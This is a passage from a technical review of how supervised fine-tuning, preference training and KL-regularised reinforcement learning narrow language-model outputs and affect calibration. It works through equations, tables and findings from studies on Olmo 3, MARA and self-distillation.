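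For a base model with too much entropy, the best $\alpha$ is above zero, so mild sharpening of whole texts would improve its predictions of human writing, even though sharpening each token separately made them worse in the temperature experiments. Sharpening whole texts is difficult because $Z_\alpha$ is a sum over every possible text. With a vocabulary of 100,000, there are $10^{5120}$ possible texts of 1,024 tokens.

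Cao and colleagues avoid this sum with a procedure called future entropy scaling. It adjusts each candidate token according to how uncertain the rest of the text would be if the model chose that token:

$$p'(y_t\mid y_{<t})\;\propto\;p(y_t\mid y_{<t})^{1+\alpha_t}\;e^{-\alpha_t H(Y_{>t}\mid y_{\le t})}$$

Here $H(Y_{>t}\mid y_{\le t})$ is the entropy of everything after token $t$, measured with natural logarithms. In the earlier example, "Yes" ends the reply and "Well" has three equally likely endings, so the future entropy after "Well" is $\ln 3$. With $\alpha_t=1$, "Yes" has weight $0.4^2=0.16$ and "Well" has weight $0.6^2/3=0.12$. After rescaling, "Yes" has probability 0.57, the same as when the probabilities of whole replies are squared. The results match exactly because the three endings are equally likely, but in general the procedure only approximates the power rule.

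The algorithm works backwards from the last position in the text. At each position it picks the $\alpha_t$ with the lowest log loss, samples many continuations to estimate future entropy, and trains predictors of that entropy for use one position earlier. If every predictor has an average error of at most $\delta$, and the slope of the log loss at each chosen $\alpha_t$ is at most $\varepsilon$, the calibration error over $T$ tokens is at most

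$$2T\delta+\sum_{t=1}^{T}(1+\alpha_t)\,\varepsilon$$

and log loss is no higher than the original model's.

The proof assumes that such predictors can be trained to work on new text, which the paper leaves for later experiments. The larger obstacle is the amount of computation, since the procedure needs a separate predictor for each combination of position and vocabulary token. For 1,024 positions and 100,000 tokens, that is about 100 million predictors, each with its own round of repeated sampling. Looking only a short way ahead takes less computation. Braverman and colleagues used one step of lookahead on a small older network and cut the perplexity of its generated text by almost 20 points. *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (Ahmed and Singh, 2026) develops a version that looks several steps ahead.

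### Confidence in answers

People who call a chatbot overconfident usually mean that it is surer of its answers than its accuracy justifies. If a model is well calibrated, about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence should be correct. A model can meet this standard on one-word trivia answers and still become badly miscalibrated over a thousand tokens of prose.

OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 made the contrast between base and post-trained models widely known. On multiple-choice questions, the pretrained model's probabilities for the options closely matched how often those options were right, and after post-training the match was clearly worse. The plots covered only one model and one question format, where the answer is a single token.

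*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest newer measurement, and it extends the comparison to open-ended questions. The researchers drew 50 answers to each question at temperature 1 and grouped those with the same meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as one. They took the largest group's share of the answers as the model's confidence, and counted the model as right if that group's answer was correct. They ran more than 650 evaluations on models from the Qwen, Gemini, Mistral and Llama families, using two sets of mathematics problems and two of factual questions.

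Base models that answered directly, in a word or a sentence, were nearly always well calibrated, even those with fewer than a billion parameters. Many instruction-tuned models were poorly calibrated, and these were typically overconfident. In one series of models built on Mistral 7B, calibration stayed fairly good after SFT but became much worse after DPO.

When base models wrote out step-by-step reasoning for mathematics problems, however, they were underconfident. On school-level problems, their most common answer was almost always right but made up only a weak plurality of the samples. If 30 of 50 attempts reach the right answer and the rest give various wrong ones, the model's measured confidence is 60%, even though it gets the question right by majority vote. Tuned models that reasoned were also underconfident on the school-level problems, but they were overconfident on a harder set.

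Nakkiran and colleagues explain good calibration in base models as a by-product of minimising log loss. Suppose a model is 70% confident on a group of questions but right on only 60% of them. Shifting some probability away from its most probable answers would lower its log loss by about 0.03 bits per question. Pretraining should make such simple improvements, provided the model can predict its confidence before it starts to write. A model can plausibly do this when asked to name a capital city, but not when the answer requires a long calculation.

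The researchers tested this condition by training small add-ons to Qwen2.5 base models to predict, from the question alone, the distribution of the model's own answers. The better a model's add-on predicted this distribution, the better calibrated the model was. They proved that calibration is equivalent to having no gains of this kind left, but have only partial proofs that pretraining removes them. The argument also applies to SFT, which minimises log loss too. It gives no reason to expect calibration after RLHF, DPO or RLVR, but does not rule it out.

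SFT can still harm calibration when the examples are few or repetitive. *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (2023) found that instruction tuning generally weakened calibration, and that more training steps usually weakened it further. The most harmful dataset, Alpaca, contains many instructions with similar format and content. LoRA, a method that trains only a small set of added weights, reduced the harm.

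*Mapping from Meaning* (2025) reports that the base version of Llama 2 was already well calibrated on individual wordings of a question, while the answers of the RLHF-trained chat version depended more on the wording.

A model's stated confidence is a separate measure, since the number is generated text and can differ from the share of sampled answers that agree. In *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025), five models mostly reported confidence above 0.90 on 10,000 reasoning problems, although their accuracy varied considerably.

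Reinforcement learning can also target calibration directly. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) proposes an extra reward for correct answers that agree with the other samples and for incorrect answers that disagree with them. This would make a model's answers more alike on questions it can solve and more varied on those it gets wrong, so better calibration does not necessarily mean more diversity.

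### Lower entropy as more efficient communication

Cheng, Tian and Xu (2026) read the drop in entropy more favourably. In *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance*, they argue that tuning reorganises uncertainty so that more of it reflects differences in meaning. They compared base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B on mathematics, coding, sentence completion and stories, with 100 answers to each of 100 prompts per task. They did not measure log loss on human text, so their results concern how entropy is distributed and do not establish whether there is too much or too little of it.

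The branching factor fell in all 12 comparisons, by between 6% and 82%. Total entropy, which is summed over the whole answer and includes uncertainty about where it stops, usually fell too, but not for stories. Gemma's branching factor on stories dropped from 8.7 to 2.2, yet its total entropy rose by 29% because the tuned model wrote longer stories. Base models often treated the prompt as a short text to complete.

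The argument for efficiency depends on two further results. The first is the correlation between an answer's length and its average entropy per token. In base models it was mostly negative, so longer answers were more predictable. Tuning raised the correlation in 11 of the 12 comparisons, most for Qwen on code, from −0.41 to 0.61. On stories it remained slightly negative for Llama and close to zero for Gemma.

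Cheng and colleagues' base models tended to become more predictable as they wrote, whereas Cao and colleagues' became less predictable. The sampling method probably explains part of the difference. Cheng and colleagues sampled only from the 100 most likely tokens at each step, which removes many of the rare tokens that derail the text, according to the error-accumulation account. They also prompted their models with tasks instead of the openings of human documents.

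The other result comes from a regression that predicts embedding distance between answers from entropy per token, controlling for length, task, prompt and model family. An increase of one standard deviation in entropy was associated with a rise of 0.69 in the log-odds of the diversity score for base models and 2.01 for tuned ones. The paper presents this as a near tripling of correlation strength, but these numbers are slopes. They measure how quickly diversity changes with entropy, and diversity can be low throughout even when the slope is steep.

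At average entropy, the same regression predicts a diversity score 0.33 log-odds lower for tuned models than for base models. Ignoring the length terms, the steeper slope for tuned models makes up for this only when entropy is at least a quarter of a standard deviation above average. Tuned models mostly have below-average entropy, where the regression predicts less diversity than for a base model with the same entropy. Cheng and colleagues call their analysis descriptive and do not identify what in the tuning causes the change.

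## How supervised fine-tuning narrows outputs, and which training stage removes the most

In the most detailed measurements so far, on the Olmo 3 models, SFT removes more diversity than any later stage. This happens even though SFT minimises the same log loss as pretraining, which rewards a model for covering everything in its data. The training examples explain much of the loss of diversity, because they usually give one answer per prompt and often come from other language models.

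### One reference answer per prompt

A model computes a raw score $z_v$ for each possible next token $v$ and converts the scores into probabilities $p(v)$. If $q(v)$ is how often token $v$ comes next in the training data after a given context, the slope of the log loss (with natural logarithms) is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_v}=p(v)-q(v)$$

Training stops changing the model's token scores once its predicted distribution $p$ equals the target distribution $q$. If the dataset had many reference answers to the same prompt, the model would learn their spread. An SFT dataset usually has only one, so $q$ is 1 for a single token and 0 for all others. Each update then raises that token's score and lowers the score of every alternative, including good ones, and the updates stop only when the model gives the reference token a probability of 1.

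*TS2* (Xu, Pillai and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this narrowing with a model that has to produce a single digit. The pretrained model spreads its probability over several digits, but after ordinary SFT nearly all of it falls on one.

Similar prompts with different responses counteract this pressure. Suppose a dataset contains a thousand requests for a story, each with a different opening line as its reference. On the first pass, the model cannot predict which opening goes with which request, so it minimises its loss by spreading probability across the whole range. On later passes it can memorise the pairs, and its more concentrated predictions may carry over to new requests. This is one reason to expect more narrowing from repeated passes over a small dataset than from a single pass over a large one.

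### Narrow teachers

Even unlimited reference answers would not keep a model's outputs varied if the answers all resembled one another. When another language model (the teacher) writes the examples, a student model that learns them perfectly also reproduces the teacher's lack of variety. The SFT data for Olmo 3's reasoning model came from two such teachers, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1.

Adding teachers has a limited effect on entropy. If $k$ teachers with answer distributions $p_1,\dots,p_k$ contribute equally, then

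$$H\!\left(\frac1k\sum_i p_i\right)\le\frac1k\sum_i H(p_i)+\log_2 k$$

A second teacher therefore adds at most one bit to the average entropy of whole answers, which is like doubling the effective number of answers. It adds the full bit only if the two teachers never give the same answer. Ten teachers add at most 3.3 bits, and teachers that learned from similar data will add much less.

### Habits that SFT reveals

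SFT may also bring out preferences that the base model already had. In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) tested this by fine-tuning the Llama 3.1 8B base model on 950 general examples plus 30 metaphors, none about the five test topics, and then requesting 100 metaphors on each topic. For four of the five topics, the image the model used most often, such as a river for time, did not appear in its fine-tuning data.

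The researchers then added a single metaphor per topic to the training data. If the metaphor used the model's favourite image for that topic, 48–92% of the new metaphors used it too. If it used the sixth most common image, only 1–12% did. The model did not adopt a food image such as "time is a sandwich" at all, and 48% of its metaphors about time still featured a river.

Fortier and colleagues conclude that SFT can amplify sameness but not introduce it. Their follow-up weakens the claim that SFT cannot introduce sameness, because five to seven copies of the sandwich metaphor were enough to teach the model to use it. Real SFT datasets can contain millions of examples, and some patterns recur far more than seven times.

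Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, searched published training data for the source of words that recent models repeat across stories. Of 20,000 stories by four recent models, 88.3% contained at least one of eleven words, including "Elias", "Elara" and "lighthouse", compared with only about 4% of the stories in Olmo 3's post-training data. That share rose from 3.0% in the SFT data to 8.0% among the preferred answers for DPO and 10.9% in the reinforcement learning data.

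The name "Elara" occurs 1.2 times per million words in the fiction used for pretraining, 108 times in the post-training stories and 1,221 times in the generated ones. Neither pretraining alone nor simple imitation of the post-training stories explains such a high rate, so training evidently favoured some examples far beyond their share of the data. Hamilton and Mimno suspect it favoured inoffensive stories, since many of the others contain adult content or copyrighted characters, but they did not retrain a model to test this.

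### Chat templates

Chat models normally receive a request inside a template that marks where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. Nearly every SFT example uses the same template, so its markers can become a cue for the style of answer that SFT taught.

*The Price of Format* (Yun, An and colleagues, 2025) compared five instruction-tuned models' answers to the same requests with and without the chat template. Across nine tasks, the answers were more diverse without the template in 41 of 45 comparisons. For Llama 3 8B, removing the template doubled the embedding distance between completions of a short story, from 0.19 to 0.38. In 1,024 replies to a request for random news, those written with the template were mostly science stories, while those written without it also covered sport, health and politics.

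Replacing the template's markers with meaningless ones restored little of this variety. Even with the plain words "user" and "assistant" as markers, answers were less diverse than those to an unformatted request. Next-token entropy was also lower with the template from early in the answer, which suggests that the model settles on a direction almost immediately.

Removing the template from a model tuned with it also makes the prompts differ from those used in tuning, so some of the extra variety may be error. Yun and colleagues therefore fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on the same examples with and without the template.

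| Format in training | Format in use | Story diversity | School mathematics, % correct | Instruction test, % correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template | Template | 0.425 | 39 | 31 |
| Template | Plain | 0.551 | 24 | 16 |
| Plain | Plain | 0.526 | 44 | 31 |

Training without the template kept most of the additional story diversity and avoided the loss of accuracy on these two tests. Outputs were more diverse than with the full template in eight of the nine tasks, though the gains on two other story tasks were small, and accuracy on a coding test fell from 16% to 13%. These results suggest that the template causes part of the narrowing, but they come from one small model and do not show how much narrowing would remain in a large assistant trained without a template.

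### A model as its own teacher

In on-policy self-distillation, a model (the student) learns from a copy of itself (the teacher) that is given a correct answer. The student writes its own answer, the teacher computes next-token probabilities for the same text, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. Unlike SFT, this procedure minimises the KL divergence from student to teacher, which penalises the student for producing text to which the teacher assigns low probability, but only weakly for leaving out text the teacher could also produce.

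Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, derived the policy that this training aims for. With a fixed teacher $\pi_0$, a correct demonstration $y^+$ and a KL penalty of weight $\beta$, and leaving out the prompt, this policy $\pi^*$ satisfies

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_0(y)}=\frac{s(y)}{1+\beta}+c,\qquad s(y)=\mathbb E_{y^+}\!\left[\log\frac{\pi_0(y\mid y^+)}{\pi_0(y)}\right]$$

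The constant $c$ is the same for every answer, and $s(y)$ measures how much more likely answer $y$ becomes, on average, when the teacher is given a demonstration. Answers that resemble common demonstrations gain the most.

Suppose a model correctly solves a problem by method A with probability 0.3 and by method B with probability 0.1. Three quarters of the demonstrations will then use A. If a demonstration of one method doubles the teacher's probability for that method and halves it for the other, the average logarithm in the formula is $+\tfrac12\ln2$ for A and $-\tfrac12\ln2$ for B. Without a KL penalty, the ratio between the methods grows from 3:1 to 6:1. With a KL penalty and a reward that treats all correct answers alike, the optimum would keep the ratio at 3:1.

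The researchers compared self-distillation with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm that scores each answer against others to the same prompt. On four sets of science questions, they obtained these averages:

| Model | Method | pass@1, % | pass@16, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | GRPO | 71.9 | 83.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | Self-distillation | 72.7 | 78.7 |
| Olmo 3 7B Instruct | GRPO | 62.0 | 84.0 |
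| Olmo 3 7B Instruct | Self-distillation | 69.1 | 75.5 |

The questions were multiple-choice, so part of GRPO's lead at 16 attempts could come from varied guessing. In a second experiment, which avoids this problem, a small Qwen model had to find paths through graphs in which each route passed through one category of things, such as birds or fruits. The self-distilled model used the fewest categories across 64 answers and failed on a harder set of graphs that required less obvious routes.

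Nicolicioiu and colleagues supplied demonstrations with correct paths from other models at several levels of diversity, but the student's variety stayed low each time. Token entropy was a poor indicator of this low variety, since the self-distilled models had higher entropy than the GRPO models on the science questions despite their flatter pass@k curves. The derivation assumes a fixed teacher, but the teacher changed along with the student in the experiments, which could strengthen the feedback further.

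### The stages of Olmo 3 compared

Karouzos and colleagues measured how much diversity each training stage removes in 13 versions of Olmo 3, all with 7 billion parameters. They tested the base model, three stages of the reasoning line (Think), three stages of the line that answers directly (Instruct) and six RL-Zero models, which are trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model. The 15 tasks included summaries, code, mathematics, stories and contested questions. They sampled 16 answers to each prompt and removed any written reasoning before comparing the answers.

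The table gives average changes in embedding distance, in percentage points of the base model's level.

| Line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

The Instruct line's SFT stage starts from the Think model after SFT, not from the base model, so the figure of −38 is the net result of two rounds of SFT. The first round removed 62 points and the second restored about 24. Karouzos and colleagues credit the recovery to the broader Instruct data, which draws on several sources, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1. They acknowledge that retraining an already narrow model may have effects of its own.

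In the Instruct line, SFT removed more than DPO on nine of the 15 tasks, including stories (49 points against 9) and the contested questions of the PRISM dataset (65 against 11). DPO removed more on the other six, among them news summaries, algebra and geometry. The researchers' description of Instruct as the line that collapses at DPO therefore holds for only some tasks.

The RL-Zero models may have kept 93% of the base model's diversity partly because training changed their behaviour less. They solved 50–61% of school mathematics problems, against 93% for the finished Think model, and a language-model judge chose their stories over the base model's only about half the time. Diversity also depended somewhat on the type of reward. Models rewarded for following instructions kept 99% of the base diversity on average, while those rewarded for working code kept 88%.

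Diversity of wording and diversity of meaning often moved in opposite directions. On stories, the finished Instruct model showed the same pattern as Think, with n-gram diversity rising from 0.23 to 0.79 while embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20. This was typical of open-ended tasks, but on school mathematics both kinds of diversity fell. On PRISM, both lines kept only 22% of the base model's embedding distance. Think's answers still contradicted one another slightly more than they agreed (an NLI score of 1.04), while Instruct's did not (0.95).

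The judge also rated stories much better after training, even though they were less varied. The base model's 16 stories per prompt had a Vendi score, roughly the number of distinct stories, of 6.9, while both finished models scored 2.6. The judge preferred the finished models' stories over those of the base model 97.3% of the time. Most of both changes had happened by the end of Think's SFT stage, when the Vendi score was 2.9 and the win rate was 96.8%.

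### Switching off the reasoning

Think models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this format might itself make their answers more alike. To test this, Karouzos and colleagues supplied an empty reasoning section so that the model would answer immediately. They report that skipping the reasoning restored no diversity.

On 12 of the 15 tasks, the finished Think model's embedding distance stayed close to its previous level, changing by between −0.06 and +0.05. On the other three, all summarisation tasks, it rose considerably. For summaries of Reddit posts, it doubled from 0.16 to 0.32, close to the base model's 0.35. But the share of summaries that the judge preferred to the reference fell from 38% to 13%, so much of the recovered variety probably came from bad summaries.

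Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026) found in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* that turning on a reasoning mode did not change how much character names repeated, which supports the broader conclusion.

### Fewer errors or fewer ideas

To see how much of the lost diversity consisted of mistakes, Karouzos and colleagues compared embedding distance among all answers ($D_a$) and among the correct ones ($D_c$) on six tasks. The share of the loss that persists among correct answers is

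$$\frac{D_c^{\text{base}}-D_c^{\text{post}}}{D_a^{\text{base}}-D_a^{\text{post}}}$$

They put this share at 83% for instructions with checkable constraints, 57–64% for mathematics and under 10% for the coding test HumanEval. They give 38% for a second coding test, MBPP, but their published distances for the finished Think model imply $(0.196-0.064)/(0.291-0.089)$, or 65%. The same calculation for Instruct gives 62%. So even within coding, the drop in diversity is mostly the removal of errors on HumanEval but mostly real narrowing on MBPP.

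When a model's correct solutions become less varied, it benefits less from majority voting, which means sampling several answers and keeping the most common one. On algebra, the Think model without reasoning and the RL-Zero model for mathematics were both right about 49% of the time on a single attempt. The RL-Zero model's correct solutions were about twice as varied, and voting over 16 answers raised its accuracy by 15 points, compared with 7 points for the Think model. On questions built around common misconceptions, voting lowered accuracy for every model because the most common answer was often the misconception.

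### Why studies blame different stages

Earlier studies disagree about which training stage narrows outputs. Karouzos and colleagues cite research that attributes the narrowing to DPO in storytelling, to the reward step in creative tasks and to SFT in reasoning. They argue that such studies did not separate the effect of the training method from the effect of the data.

*The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026) argues that DPO narrows outputs more than SFT does. Liu sampled ten answers to each TruthfulQA question from successive versions of Zephyr, a model built on Mistral 7B, and grouped answers that shared enough word pairs. All ten answers fell into a single group for 0.0% of questions with the base model, 1.5% after SFT and 4.0% after DPO. Average token entropy also fell more at DPO (by 26%) than at SFT (by 10%). Even after DPO, the answers to 96% of questions still fell into more than one group.

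Grouping answers by shared words can miss narrowing at SFT, because it counts paraphrases of one idea as different answers. In Liu's main test of a post-trained model, all answers to a question fell into one group for 40% of questions when grouped by word pairs, but for 79% when grouped by embeddings. The training recipe also mattered. Tulu 3, another openly documented model, had single-group answers on only 0.5% of questions after its DPO and reinforcement learning.

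On TruthfulQA, the stage that removed the most diversity differed between the two Olmo 3 lines. The Instruct line lost 8 points at SFT and 48 at DPO, which agrees with Liu. The Think line lost 66 at SFT and 13 at DPO. Both lines used the same sequence of methods, so the method alone cannot determine where most of the loss occurs.

How much diversity a stage removes depends partly on how much remains when it begins. On average, Instruct had 62% of the base model's diversity before DPO and lost 23 points, or 37% of what was left. Think had 38% and lost 4 points, about a tenth of what was left. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that when a model's answers are already alike, the preferred and rejected answers are both close to what it would write anyway, so DPO changes little. *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (2025) is consistent with this explanation. It reports that useful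 differences between answers did not collapse, and sometimes increased, when preference training continued from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which had already been post-trained.

Which stage appears to narrow outputs the most also depends on the task. Fortier and colleagues tested Tulu 3 and Olmo 3 on 100 open-ended requests and found that answers were already very similar after SFT and became only modestly more similar at later stages. They didn't test base models in this comparison, so it can't show how much diversity SFT itself removed. The small effect of DPO matches what Karouzos and colleagues found for Instruct on stories and contested questions. If they had tested the same model line only on algebra or news summaries, they would have found that DPO removed the most diversity.

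Data composition could therefore plausibly explain much of the disagreement, but the Olmo 3 comparison does not isolate it. The two lines differ in their starting point, answer format and preference pairs as well as their teachers, and no experiment changed only the SFT data. All 13 models are the same size and come from one family, and the researchers sampled from all of them at temperature 0.6. That setting had too small an effect on the base model to explain the losses at SFT, but the researchers did not test the post-trained models at other temperatures.

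Karouzos and colleagues advise developers who value diversity to draw SFT examples from several models. Fortier and colleagues are less hopeful, because they think more varied examples may not remove preferences learned in pretraining. The final figures for Olmo 3 give some support to their caution. Instruct had broader data than Think and lost its diversity later, but still finished with slightly less of it.

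## How preference data and the reward objective concentrate probability

SFT narrows outputs largely through its examples. Preference training and reinforcement learning can also narrow them through their objective, which usually combines a reward with a KL penalty. The model that best satisfies this objective often puts nearly all its probability on one answer, so a model can lose variety even when training works as intended.

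### The optimum of reward with a KL penalty

Let $r(y)$ be the reward for answer $y$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the reference model and $\beta$ the weight of the KL penalty. Leaving out the prompt, and using natural logarithms from here on, the policy $\pi$ should maximise

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

To find the optimum, define a distribution that multiplies each reference probability by $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ and rescales the results to sum to 1:

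$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Taking logarithms gives $r(y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}+\beta\log Z$. When we substitute this into the objective, the reference probabilities cancel:

$$J(\pi)=\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The first term does not depend on $\pi$, and the KL divergence is zero only when the two distributions agree, so $\pi^*$ is the only optimum. Huang and colleagues' sharpening formula is the special case in which the reward is the base model's own log-probability. Dividing the formula for one answer by the formula for another removes $Z$:

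$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)}\;e^{(r(y_1)-r(y_2))/\beta}$$

These formulas assume that the policy can represent any distribution over answers and that training finds the optimal one. Real training may stop well short of that optimum.

Suppose the reference model gives three answers the probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The table shows the optimum for different rewards.

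| Rewards | $\beta$ | Optimal probabilities | First answer to second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0 | 0.1 | 0.67, 0.33, 0.00 | 2 to 1 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 0.01 | 0.67, 0.33, 0.00 | 2 to 1 |
| 1, 0.9, 0 | 0.1 | 0.84, 0.16, 0.00 | 5.4 to 1 |
| 1, 0.9, 0 | 0.01 | 1.00, 0.00, 0.00 | 44,000 to 1 |
| 0.9, 1, 0 | 0.1 | 0.42, 0.58, 0.00 | 1 to 1.4 |
| 0.9, 1, 0 | 0.01 | 0.00, 1.00, 0.00 | 1 to 11,000 |

When the first two answers have equal rewards, their probabilities stay at a ratio of 2 to 1 for every $\beta$. This is usual in RLVR, where every correct answer earns a reward of 1. A correct method that the reference model seldom uses stays just as rare relative to a common correct one, and weakening the KL penalty does not change that ratio.

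When rewards differ, even a small gap can put nearly all the probability on the higher-scoring answer. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) give the example of $\beta=0.001$, which they describe as a common setting. If the reference model gives two answers equally often, a reward gap of 0.1 then makes the better one about $10^{43}$ times as likely as the other. They interpret setting $\beta$ as choosing between higher-scoring answers that the reference model seldom gives and lower-scoring ones that it often gives. In the last two rows of the table, the two answers are equally likely only at $\beta=0.1/\ln 2$, or about 0.14, where the preference flips.

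### Reverse and forward KL

The penalty above is a reverse KL, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$, which averages over the policy's own answers. A forward KL, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$, averages over the reference model's answers. Textbooks call minimising the reverse KL "mode seeking" and minimising the forward KL "mass covering", which suggests that switching to the forward KL would preserve variety.

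The contrast between reverse and forward KL arises when the fitted distribution is too simple for its target. A single bell curve fitted to a target with two peaks settles on one peak under the reverse KL and stretches across both under the forward KL. GX-Chen and colleagues point out that a language model is flexible enough to match both peaks, so minimizing either divergence gives the same distribution. The result then depends on whether the target has two peaks.

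Switching the direction of the penalty also changes the target. With a forward KL penalty, the optimum is

$$\pi_{\text{fwd}}(y)=\frac{\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\Lambda-r(y)}$$

where $\Lambda$ is the number above the highest reward that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Answers with equal rewards again keep their reference ratio. With rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0 in the example, the ratio of the first answer to the second is 4.7 to 1 at $\beta=0.1$ and 34 to 1 at $\beta=0.01$. This is much milder than 44,000 to 1, so the direction does make a difference when rewards are unequal. But the second answer still gets less than 3% of the probability at the lower $\beta$.

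### Changing the reward to even out good answers

Since the optimum has a known form, GX-Chen and colleagues work backwards from the distribution they want. Their method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), sets a threshold for a good answer. Among the good answers in a batch, it picks the one with the highest reference probability as an anchor, $z$, and gives every good answer the new reward

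$$\bar r(y)=r(z)+\beta\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

Answers below the threshold keep their original reward. With the new reward, $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{\bar r(y)/\beta}$ has the same value for every good answer, so the optimum makes them all equally likely. In the example with two correct answers and $\beta=0.1$, the second answer's reward rises from 1 to 1.07, and each answer's probability becomes one half.

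The bonus is largest for the answers least likely under the reference model, so a bad answer that wrongly passes the reward check could also receive a large bonus. MARA also treats every distinct text as a separate answer, so an idea with ten good wordings gets ten times the probability of an idea with one.

GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B to output either 1 or 2, with the same reward for both. With ordinary KL penalties of various strengths, all but one run ended up producing only one of the numbers, usually 1, which the starting model already preferred. Many of the MARA runs produced the two numbers about equally often.

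They then trained Qwen3-1.7B on chat prompts against a reward model. They tested it on NoveltyBench's hand-picked prompts and measured quality with a different reward model. RLOO in the table is another reinforcement learning algorithm.

| Model | Quality | N-gram diversity (EAD) | Embedding diversity | Distinct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.17 | 0.413 | 0.220 | 4.01 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 0.497 | 0.193 | 3.96 |
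| RLOO | 1.28 | 0.514 | 0.192 | 3.88 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 1.45 | 0.543 | 0.186 | 4.14 |
| MARA, forward KL | 1.60 | 0.568 | 0.193 | 4.62 |

MARA improved quality and n-gram diversity but not embedding diversity. The counts of distinct answers have standard errors of about 0.25, and only the forward-KL version leads the ordinary methods by much more than that. In a drug-design test, MARA found slightly more high-scoring molecules than the existing method (6,834 against 6,569 in one setting), but it did not consistently increase broad structural variety.

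The formula for the optimum cannot fully explain the experiment with 1 and 2. With equal rewards, both numbers should have kept their starting ratio, but nearly every ordinary run lost one of them, and not always the less likely one. Something during training must have pushed the policy past the optimum.

### Expected reward without a KL penalty

If $\beta$ is zero, the objective has no single optimum, because every mixture of the top-scoring answers earns the same expected reward. The course of training then determines which mixture the model learns. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026) argue in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* that training leads to mode collapse.

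Their proof does not require training to reach an optimum, but it idealises the process in other ways. The policy has one adjustable score per outcome and follows the exact gradient in infinitely small steps. Let $p_i$ be the probability of outcome $i$ and $a_i$ its advantage, meaning its reward minus the policy's current average. Then

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j}=p_i\,a_i-p_j\,a_j$$

The probabilities appear on the right-hand side because the policy produces common outcomes more often, so those outcomes contribute more to each update. If the right-hand side stays at or above some positive value, the ratio grows exponentially. An outcome that gains probability gets a larger update next time, which Sinha and colleagues call a rich-get-richer loop.

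Their equation supports a weaker claim than their conclusion that collapse is inevitable even when rewards are equal. If every outcome has the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the probabilities don't change. If there are two correct answers and a wrong one, the more common correct answer gains probability relative to the other, but more and more slowly, because the advantages shrink as wrong answers become rarer.

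For example, if three answers start with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and have rewards of 1, 1 and 0, solving the equation gives a ratio between the two correct answers that rises from 2:1 to about 4:1 by the time the wrong answer's probability falls to 1%, and to about 10:1 when it reaches 0.1%. The equation leaves out the randomness of sampling, which might explain why some of GX-Chen and colleagues' runs settled on the less likely number. Adding a KL penalty changes the objective and pulls answers with equal rewards back towards their ratio in the reference model.

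Sinha and colleagues' remedy, inverse probability scaling, divides each outcome's reward by its current probability and treats the result as a fixed number when computing the update. This cancels the extra weight of common outcomes. Each score $z_i$ then changes at the rate

$$\frac{dz_i}{dt}=r_i-p_i\sum_k r_k$$

The changes stop when $p_i=r_i/\sum_k r_k$, so each outcome's probability is proportional to its reward. Rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0 lead to probabilities of 0.53, 0.47 and 0. The drawback is that mediocre outcomes also keep some probability. A hundred outcomes with a reward of 0.1 would together be ten times as likely as a single outcome with a reward of 1.

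The method estimates each outcome's probability from its frequency in a group of sampled answers, with a lower limit to prevent extreme rewards. The researchers tested it on HypoSpace, a benchmark in which each problem has a known, finite set of valid answers. Replacing ordinary GRPO with this method raised the share of valid answers that the trained model found from 16% to 44% for causal graphs, from 32% to 90% for three-dimensional structures and from 9.5% to 61% for Boolean programs.

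These tasks suit the method because a program can easily check whether two answers are the same. In a group of long essays, every text is likely to be different, so all are equally frequent and the scaling favours none of them. The method would first need a classifier to group the essays by meaning. Even in Sinha and colleagues' grid experiment, where many routes led to two equally good endpoints, the method preserved both endpoints but only a few routes to each.

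### How a majority becomes near-unanimity

In RLHF, reward models usually learn from raters' comparisons through the Bradley–Terry model, which links rewards to the share $p$ of raters who prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$:

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(y_1)-r(y_2))}}$$

The reward gap is therefore $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, and the optimum with a KL penalty gives

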